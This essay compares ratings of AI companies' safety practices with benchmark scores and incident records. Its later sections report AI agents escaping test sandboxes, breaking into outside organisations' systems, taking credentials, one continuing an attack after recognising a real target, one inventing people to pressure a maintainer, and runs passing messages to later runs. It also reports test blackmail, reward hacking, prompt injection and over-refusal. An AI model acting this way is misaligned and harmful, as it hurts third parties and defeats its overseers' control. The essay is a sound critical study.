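The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists the company's answers and the reason for each score. Anthropic met three of the 34 upstream items: it described how it acquires data, named its web crawler and explained how websites can block the crawler, and told users how it may train on their conversations.

It did not name its five largest public datasets. It also withheld:

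- whom it licenses data from and what it pays them
- how much data it used, and in which languages
- how much computing power, energy and water the training took
- what the model cost to build

For 27 of the 100 items, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and kept private to protect its competitive position. Google gave the same reason in more detail, saying that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods.

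A few failures were close. Anthropic has announced that it trains models on Google's and Amazon's hardware, but it lost a point because it did not say which company supplied the computing power for Claude Opus 4. It also disclosed what kinds of input and output its models handle but not their size or architecture, and argued that it deserved the point or that the researchers should split the item.

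Anthropic also questioned the purpose of some items. Asked how many outsiders had early access to its model, it named two government institutes but gave no figures for customers, and said it could not see how such a number related to how responsibly it was acting. The objection is fair if the total is read as a safety score, because the total includes items such as the water used in training, which has no bearing on whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

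On some items, safety may be a reason to withhold information. A company earns a point for publishing the code and prompts behind its risk tests, so that outsiders can repeat them. Only IBM earned this point. Anthropic keeps some of its tests private because they contain dangerous material, and because published questions might end up in later models' training data and spoil the test. A company also earns a point for releasing its model's weights, although FLI counts the release against it.

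A company can also earn a point by reporting an alarming result. Anthropic met the item on risk evaluation partly because its system card reported a test in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. It is reasonable to reward that disclosure, but the point isn't evidence that the model is safe. The index measures openness, which would indicate safety only if open companies also tended to be careful, and the index can't check whether they are.

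### Equal scores on risk

The percentages that Wan and colleagues publish for each area show where Anthropic's 2025 lead over OpenAI comes from. Converted to points, some of the main areas look like this:

| Area | Items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring training data | 12 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Computing power and environmental cost | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Risks | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
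| Safeguards built into the model | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Data on how people use the model | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy on acceptable use | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the same scores for risks and for safeguards, the two areas closest to the concerns of the extreme-risk raters. Both are well ahead of Google and Meta in these areas. Anthropic leads by 11 points mainly because it is more open about its training data, outsiders' access to its models, how people use Claude and the rules users must follow. For example, it has published an analysis of a million conversations and studies of the kinds of work people do with Claude.

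OpenAI met only two items that Anthropic missed, one on rewards for people who report flaws in its models and one on what happens to users' data when they ask for it to be deleted.

FLI's panel likewise graded Anthropic above OpenAI on information sharing and gave the two companies the same grades on risk assessment and existential safety. The Stanford researchers found a similar pattern using fixed yes-or-no standards and mostly different items, so FLI's panel is less likely to have invented Anthropic's advantage in openness out of sympathy for the company. The similarity also makes it harder to argue that this advantage shows better preparation for extreme risks.

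### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this for all 16.

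The researchers split the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and checked each one against what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. One promise, for instance, was to empower "trust and safety" teams, which deal with the misuse of a company's products. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection did.

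OpenAI came first, meeting 25 of the 30 items (83%). Anthropic met 24 (80%), Google 23 (77%), Microsoft 22 (73%), and Amazon and Meta 20 each (67%). Apple came last with four. The average was 53%.

| Commitment | Average of 16 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
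| Securing model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 100% | 71% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir, a data company, has 0% in one list and 100% in another. In either case, most companies had published nothing that showed they were protecting their weights. The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero on it.

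OpenAI ranks first, but it leads Anthropic by only one item, which is weak evidence of a difference between them. The two scorers initially disagreed on 24% of their decisions, equivalent to about seven items for a typical company, and much of the wording they interpreted was vague. The order also depends on which commitments are counted. Anthropic scored zero on all three items under the commitment on society's greatest challenges, which cover research on problems such as climate change and cancer, training for students and workers, and helping citizens understand AI. Without those items, Anthropic would lead with 24 of 27 to OpenAI's 23. If all eight commitments were instead included and weighted equally, OpenAI's lead would grow from three percentage points to eight.

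Companies that make no audio or images could earn points for the commitment to mark such content without doing anything. Anthropic, whose models produce text, seems to have earned four of its 24 points that way. The scorers also gave companies credit for a helpful step even if they also did something that worked against it. Meta received a passing score on protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

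The study is in effect an audit of published evidence that companies kept their promises. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is fair to expect public evidence because the companies made their promises so publicly. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done. They also want future agreements to make clear whether companies changed what they did because of a promise. The study's scores can't show this, since a company gets the same credit for a practice it would have followed anyway.

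Anthropic and OpenAI again tie on the items most closely related to extreme risk. They were the only two companies that tested for every kind of danger the White House had listed, including help with biological and chemical weapons and models that copy themselves. They were also the only two that passed the item on sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

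This agreement with the transparency index deserves less weight because Klyman and Bommasani worked on both studies and the White House study used the index's method.

### The Seoul pledge

Sixteen companies, again including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Their promise to publish safety frameworks is easy to check, and by SaferAI's count six companies had not kept it.

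Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all published frameworks, so a pass-or-fail audit gives them the same result. Anthropic had released its RSP eight months before the summit and didn't have to do anything new to keep this promise, so the result is weak evidence of whether it keeps promises when doing so is difficult. Its decision to drop the pause commitment from the RSP is better evidence, but an audit that checks only whether a framework exists would not include it.

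The signatories also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index met its item on such thresholds. Mistral and xAI, which both signed at Seoul, did not, although xAI published the final version of its framework in August 2025, after the researchers had gathered their evidence. A company earns the point by stating a threshold, even one that is far too high.

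### Company policies in October 2023

On 27 October 2023, just before it hosted the first AI safety summit, the British government published 42 practices that it thought frontier developers should follow. Six companies released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge published a quick comparison of the policies with the practices, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023).

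Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for every practice it met, one for every practice it might have met and none for those it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score, and the team published its spreadsheet so that readers could try different scores.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
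| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

Anthropic led OpenAI by about seven points out of 84, partly because of timing. The government wanted companies to say in advance what they would do as their models became more dangerous. Anthropic had published its RSP the month before and was the only one of the six with such a policy. OpenAI, which had announced a team to write one, and Google DeepMind, which said it was preparing its own, both lost points for being later.

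Anthropic lost most of its points on controls over training data. It seems to have thought the government was asking only about users' data, and it did not explain how it collected or audited its other training data. It also did poorly on training data in the Stanford index two years later, when it understood the questions but declined to answer many of them.

The Leverhulme scores measure how closely a company's stated policies matched what a government had asked for, much as SaferAI measures the quality of written frameworks. They don't show whether the companies followed their policies. All six companies met the practice of conducting safety research, which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded it too loosely. None met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

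This rating is also not a fully independent check on the others. Stein-Perlman, who later built AI Lab Watch, co-wrote it, and the team hoped its comparison would encourage a "race to the top", the phrase Amodei uses for Anthropic's strategy. But the government chose the 42 practices, which cover much more than extreme risk.

The first Stanford index came out in the same month and ranked the companies in almost the opposite order. Meta scored 18 points higher than Anthropic on transparency but 34 percentage points lower on safety policy. OpenAI scored 12 points higher than Anthropic on transparency and eight percentage points lower on safety policy. The companies had hardly changed between the two publications, so the reversal must come mostly from differences in the questions. Stanford's researchers asked what had gone into a model, and Meta could answer more fully because it released its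 model openly. The British government asked about controlling access to models and preventing misuse, and Meta's open release lost it most of its points there.

Both ratings also appeared only weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. They are therefore two of the few external scores from when OpenAI still had directors with EA backgrounds, and could serve as a baseline for judging what changed after those directors left.

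## Model tests and incident records

The ratings are based mostly on documents. Good documents matter for safety only if the companies that write them also have better-behaved models and fewer serious accidents. If they do, the ratings have predictive validity, meaning companies with higher scores now tend to have better outcomes later. Outsiders can check this by testing the models and looking at what they have done.

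### Four safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. FLI gave its panel the results of four safety benchmarks as part of the evidence on current harms.

HELM Safety, from Stanford, averages five tests of whether a model resists attempts to extract harmful answers, avoids social prejudice, and answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures how often a model appropriately refuses 5,694 requests that would break regulations or company policies. TrustLLM, which 45 research institutions built, averages scores for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.

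The fourth, a dashboard from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety (CAIS), averages six tests. They cover whether a model lies under pressure, declines hazardous questions about viruses, overstates its confidence, gives in to attackers, and deceives or harms characters in text games. Lower scores are better on the dashboard, unlike on the other three.

FLI collected these results in May 2026. The companies appear in the order of their overall FLI scores.

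| Company | Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | – | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
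| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Mistral came last on all four, as it did in the index. The other companies' results match the index less well. Alibaba Cloud had the best HELM Safety score and Z.ai had the best AIR-Bench score, although FLI's panel gave both companies a D- overall and an F for risk assessment.

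A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. FLI's overall ranking has a rank correlation of about 0.6 with AIR-Bench, 0.7 with HELM Safety and TrustLLM, and 0.8 with the CAIS dashboard. Without Mistral, the correlations fall to between 0.4 and 0.7. The FLI panel saw these benchmark results before grading, so its grades are not fully independent of them.

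Z.ai's model may rank first on AIR-Bench partly because it refuses too many requests. A model that refused everything would score very well on AIR-Bench, even though it would be useless. On the HELM test that includes harmless requests, Z.ai's model scored 0.46, while every other model scored at least 0.75.

Anthropic has no clear lead over OpenAI on the four benchmarks, since each company did better on two. Anthropic's advantage on the CAIS dashboard comes almost entirely from the virology questions, and without them the averages would be 33.3 and 33.9. OpenAI's lower grade for current harms is therefore probably due more to its incident record than to these tests.

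Some of Google's figures look wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero on HELM's multiple-choice test of social prejudice, which is worse than random guessing, probably because the scoring software could not match the format of the model's answers. Its HELM average of 0.87 seems to leave that test out, and including the zero would lower it to 0.70. Its AIR-Bench average is listed as 0.77, but an average cannot be lower than all four of its category scores, as this one is.

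Even accurate scores can mislead if they mainly measure how capable a model is. FLI cites Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability and with the computing power used in training. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a more capable model as a safer one. A model's score on a truthfulness test, for example, depends partly on how many facts it knows. Frontier developers would therefore tend to outscore smaller companies on such a test, regardless of what either spent on safety.

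FLI says that the CAIS tests have a low correlation with general ability. The CAIS dashboard's order also matches FLI's overall ranking better than any other benchmark's does. This is mild evidence that the index measures more than model quality, but eight companies are too few for it to be stronger.

### Newer tests of safeguards and agents

FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran a more demanding comparison in July 2026. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested whether four models' safeguards would stop someone seeking help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. FAR.AI estimated that the cost of reliably defeating the safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between models.

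FAR.AI warns that its result is "a floor, not a clean bill of health", because it tried only some possible attacks. But it tested all four models under the same conditions and found that other developers already used defences against every weakness. The gap therefore reflects what companies chose to build, which makes it better evidence about their safety practices than a refusal benchmark.

The result fits FLI's grades for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but not its grade for Google DeepMind, which was only 0.27 points behind OpenAI and 1.36 ahead of xAI. Timing may explain some of the mismatch, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was already available when FLI collected its benchmark results in May, and Fable 5 came out in June.

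Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has since tested newer models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's results for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

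Google did best on a different danger, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate for an open model from Nvidia was 94.3%. A single safety score for Google would depend on how much weight this result got relative to a smaller Google model's result on the other danger.

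According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan pays for its public tests and controls the conclusions. But Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so another group should repeat the test in which OpenAI came first. Even then, a small difference between OpenAI and Anthropic would matter less than the gap between their models and those that cheated more than half the time.

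### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, the month after FLI stopped collecting evidence, the two companies at the top of its index disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. Developers usually run such tests without the safeguards used in public products, to find out the most a model can do.

OpenAI's case was the larger one. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents escaped a test environment meant to be sealed, compromised part of the company's research systems, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this. The agents were mainly looking for answers to their test problems, but they also took credentials and some private data.

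In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal service. It made repairs and restarted the tests without grasping the wider problem. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days later. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

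OpenAI quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It now requires automatic monitoring of its strongest models' reasoning in training and tests that involve software tools. It already had such monitoring but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

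The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

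Three models were responsible, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company, but continued the attack in all four of its runs. It gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly decided that it was not. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.
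- An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began. Four days later it tried to contact the three organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes among the later responses.

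Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information. This explanation is reasonable for the research model but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after working out the truth. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer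 into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no resulting harm. It accepted part of the blame because its staff had set up some of the exercises incorrectly, which made them appear impossible for the agent to complete within the rules. AISI now plans to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two testing bodies, including AISI, had found more cases of hacking by the two companies' models, and that some attempts had succeeded. But METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The way a tester sets up an exercise probably affects the results a great deal.

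### Why counting incidents does not rank companies

A simple count of the cases in FLI's list of earlier incidents can be badly misleading. The list contains five cases for OpenAI, two for Anthropic and one for Mistral, the company with the lowest safety score. In Mistral's case, hackers stole the company's source code.

The cases also differ in kind. In one of Anthropic's, a group that the company says was Chinese state-sponsored used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 targets in 2025. Google's include a lawsuit from a father who says the Gemini chatbot drove his 36-year-old son to suicide. Google replied that Gemini had repeatedly referred the son to a crisis hotline. Meta's entry includes a $375 million penalty in New Mexico for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children. Meta had tried to keep any mention of its chatbots out of that trial, so the verdict is weak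 evidence about its AI.

The number of incidents on record depends on four things:

recorded incidents = opportunities × chance of an incident × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

Only the second term measures how safely a model behaves. Suppose one company's models cause incidents half as often as a rival's, but the company detects and discloses three times as large a share of them. If both companies' models had the same number of opportunities to cause incidents, the first company would have 50% more incidents on record.

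More users and more tests both create more opportunities for harm. A company that never tests its models' hacking ability cannot have an accident during such a test. More capable models can do things that weaker ones would fail at, which raises the chance of a serious incident even if the company takes more care. Anthropic's six runs became public only because the company searched for them and published what it found. Revealing more makes a company look worse in an incident count, whereas disclosure bias in policy ratings makes it look better.

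### What a fair rate would need

AISI's figures come closest to a fair comparison because AISI gave several models the same exercises and published the number of runs. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). The other five models never did so in a combined 44 runs.

The runs were connected, because one agent left messages, accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort. If each run had been independent, chance alone would have produced a split this uneven between Mythos 5 and Sol only about 2% of the time. Since the runs were connected, the difference between the models could be real, or one unlucky run could have caused much of it.

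In its own review, Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 Claude runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate for Mythos 5 is nearly 5,000 times as high, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, covered several models, and included every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. AISI also counted failed attempts, used hard exercises, and deliberately made the internet available.

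OpenAI's investigation shows how much such conditions matter. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test behind the Hugging Face incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another during the incident. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

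A fair rate for tests would be the number of runs with a serious violation divided by the number of comparable runs. Each model would need the same tasks, internet access and safeguards, and no way to pass messages to later runs. The testers would have to search every model's records equally hard and count failed attempts in the same way.

Rates of harm to the public should be calculated per unit of use, such as conversations or hours, with separate rates for groups at higher risk. The transparency index found that companies publish little of this data, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI faces more lawsuits over suicide because ChatGPT is more dangerous or because more people use it.

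### Whether the response is better evidence

A company's response depends less on how many users it has. The July incidents also left detailed dates to compare.

| | First known event | Staff recognised the problem | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unauthorised internet access on 26 May; Hugging Face breach on 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
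| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Anthropic took about three months to discover its first case, longer than OpenAI took to understand its own. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three cases within two days and disclosed them within a week. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after making the connection, but its staff had seen warnings eight weeks earlier. Neither company's record is clearly better, since Anthropic's monitoring missed the activity and OpenAI noticed some of it but did not act on what it meant.

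The earlier cases show larger differences. On 4 January 2026, xAI blamed its users for illegal images made with Grok. Eleven days later it announced new restrictions, but reporters found that the separate Grok app could still produce sexualised images of real people. Researchers estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including some 23,000 depicting children. OpenAI banned the account of a future mass shooter in Canada eight months before the attack, reportedly after 12 employees urged it to tell the police. It apologised after the attack and made its rules on police referrals more flexible. Anthropic banned the accounts in the spying case, warned the targets and published a report, although critics wanted more technical detail.

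Companies' responses also have weaknesses as evidence, because companies write most of the accounts themselves and respond faster and more fully when the press is watching. Outside investigators can help, but only if they can examine enough of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their report therefore did not cover the missed warnings of May and June.

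Anthropic has gone further, though only recently. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the company's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* described a new arrangement that gives six METR staff access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team. They can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions.

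This kind of access can produce findings that a company might not reach by itself. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access, but METR's doubt is a reason not to rely on the company's own judgement of whether its models have crossed its thresholds.

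### How well the ratings predicted events

The ratings predicted some large differences between companies. xAI's F from FLI is consistent with its weak safeguards in FAR.AI's test, its high rate of reward hacking and its handling of the Grok images. Mistral's last place matches its benchmark results. Google is harder to rank, because its models did very well in tests of one danger and badly in tests of others.

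Anthropic leads in the ratings, but the evidence does not show that its models behave more safely than OpenAI's. The two companies split FLI's four benchmarks, and both held up in FAR.AI's test. OpenAI's best model did less reward hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's exercises, but OpenAI's agents caused the most extensive known break-in. None of these comparisons is decisive.

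The July incidents also don't prove that the ratings ranked the developers in reverse order. Nobody has published an equally thorough search of test records from xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, so their lack of similar disclosures is weak evidence about their safety.

The incidents expose a gap in what FLI grades. OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment partly because it tested for the broadest range of dangers, and its agents attacked Hugging Face during such testing. None of the six indicators in that domain measures whether a company can contain the models it tests, so a company could raise its grade by running more dangerous tests even in an insecure environment.

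FLI's existential safety domain addressed the problem more directly, with one indicator covering how companies monitor and control models internally. The panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ in that domain, far below their grades for information sharing. In July, the month of the breach, FLI also published advice that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely. The low existential safety grade for both companies was a better guide to what happened than the difference between their overall scores.

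## Whether the ratings confirm one another

On 17 July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its Summer 2025 index of AI companies, and SaferAI released new scores for the companies' written safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered the SaferAI scores the next day. Anthropic came first in both the FLI and SaferAI ratings. It also led on AI Lab Watch (2025), whose scores were current to 13 July. These three results confirm one another only to the extent that the raters are independent.

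### A calculation with five companies

Five companies appear in both FLI's index and SaferAI's ratings from that day.

| Company | FLI score | FLI rank | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 1 | 35% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 3 | 20% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 4 | 18% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
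| Meta | 1.06 | 5 | 22% | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The usual formula for a rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of companies, and Σd², the sum of the last column, is 6. The correlation is therefore 1 − 36/120, or 0.70.

This apparently good agreement is very weak evidence because it covers only five companies. They can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those would match FLI's order at least as well as SaferAI's did. A rater who ranked the companies at random would match FLI's order this closely about 12% of the time.

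The correlation is also unstable. Google DeepMind and Meta were only two percentage points apart in SaferAI's ratings, and reversing their order would raise the correlation to 0.90. The correlation between FLI's July 2026 index and the ratings in SaferAI's later paper is also 0.90 for the same five companies, but this is because Meta and xAI changed places in FLI's index while SaferAI's order stayed the same.

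In 2025, the ratings agreed only about the top two companies. Among Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the rank correlation is −0.5, although three companies are too few for that to mean much either.

AI Lab Watch allows two more comparisons. It ranked Google DeepMind second, OpenAI third, Meta fourth and xAI fifth. The table below also gives the ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves, not just their order.

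| Pair of ratings, July 2025 | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FLI and SaferAI | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| FLI and AI Lab Watch | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 0.70 | 0.68 |

### What sustainability ratings show about disagreement

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which investors use to judge companies' conduct, date from the 1980s, long before AI safety groups began publishing ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading ESG ratings across 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings.

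The AI ratings may not agree better than ESG ratings do, even though two of the three ordinary correlations above are higher than the best ESG pair's. A standard 95% range for a correlation of 0.86 among five companies runs from about −0.1 to 0.99, so the true agreement between FLI and SaferAI could be worse than that of the worst ESG pair or nearly perfect.

Berg and colleagues suggest that credit raters agree so closely partly because creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability that a borrower will default. ESG performance has no such definition, so each rater partly decides what it means. The same is true of AI safety, and nobody can yet check a safety rating against a long record of whether catastrophes happened.

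To find out why ESG raters disagree, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each rater combined them. Berg and colleagues then divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Raters judge the same attribute by different indicators | 56% |
| Scope | Raters consider different attributes | 38% |
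| Weight | Raters give the same attributes different importance | 6% |

Two ESG raters differ in measurement if, for example, one judges a company's treatment of workers by how many leave and the other by how many sue. They differ in scope if only one of them considers lobbying.

Scope seems to matter more in the AI case. SaferAI ranked Meta above Google DeepMind, while FLI and AI Lab Watch ranked it well below. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their exclusive focus on frameworks. Meta described concrete ways its models could cause a catastrophe and earned 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of any company. Google's framework was vaguer, and under SaferAI's rules its research and system cards could not make up for that. Both companies got a D+ in the one FLI domain that covered frameworks in 2025, which is consistent with SaferAI's scores of 22% for Meta and 20% for Google.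 FLI ranked Google higher because of its grades in the other five domains.

Scope also helps explain why FLI ranked OpenAI above Google DeepMind while AI Lab Watch ranked them the other way around. FLI graded current harms and governance, but AI Lab Watch had no categories for them. Averaging FLI's letter grades without those two domains shrinks OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind from 0.28 points to 0.08.

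Nobody can repeat the full ESG analysis on the AI ratings, because FLI's reviewers do not score individual indicators. For the same reason, nobody can test for what Berg and colleagues call the "rater effect", in which a rater's general view of a company influences the scores it gives on particular topics. Among ESG raters, the effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An FLI reviewer who thinks of Anthropic as the careful company could easily let that view influence their scores without noticing.

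According to SaferAI's paper, the ratings complement one another because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. If so, Anthropic's three first places show that it did well on several dimensions, but they are not repeated measurements of the same one.

### What the raters take from one another

The ratings also share material. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in its Summer 2025 report that its safety frameworks domain "imports" SaferAI's assessment and its existential safety domain uses AI Lab Watch's tracker of safety research. FLI's reviewers still assigned the grades, but in these two domains they worked partly from evidence that another rater selected and analysed.

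The Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed the arrangement for the 2026 edition. SaferAI supplied its indicators and underlying evidence, and FLI's own panel did all of the scoring. FLI also updated AI Lab Watch's tracker and added companies that the tracker had never covered. The reviewers therefore had more independence than before, although SaferAI's criteria still determined what they looked for in a framework.

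FLI did most of the borrowing, drawing on both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. SaferAI's paper cites AI Lab Watch for facts about xAI's conduct, but the paper's scores depend only on the frameworks. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch are therefore the most independent pair, and their ordinary correlation, 0.68, is the lowest of the three. FLI agrees more closely with each of them. Either shared evidence or FLI's broader coverage could explain this, but five companies are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

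The Future of Life Institute (FLI) discloses in its reports that its index uses SaferAI's analysis, but readers of its other publications could miss this. *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025), an FLI newsletter for more than 44,000 subscribers, presented SaferAI's results as "similar to the findings" of FLI's index without mentioning that the index had used SaferAI's analysis.

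Shared evidence makes agreement less informative because an error in the evidence can affect both ratings. Suppose that each rating has three parts:

rating = true safety + shared error + the rater's own error

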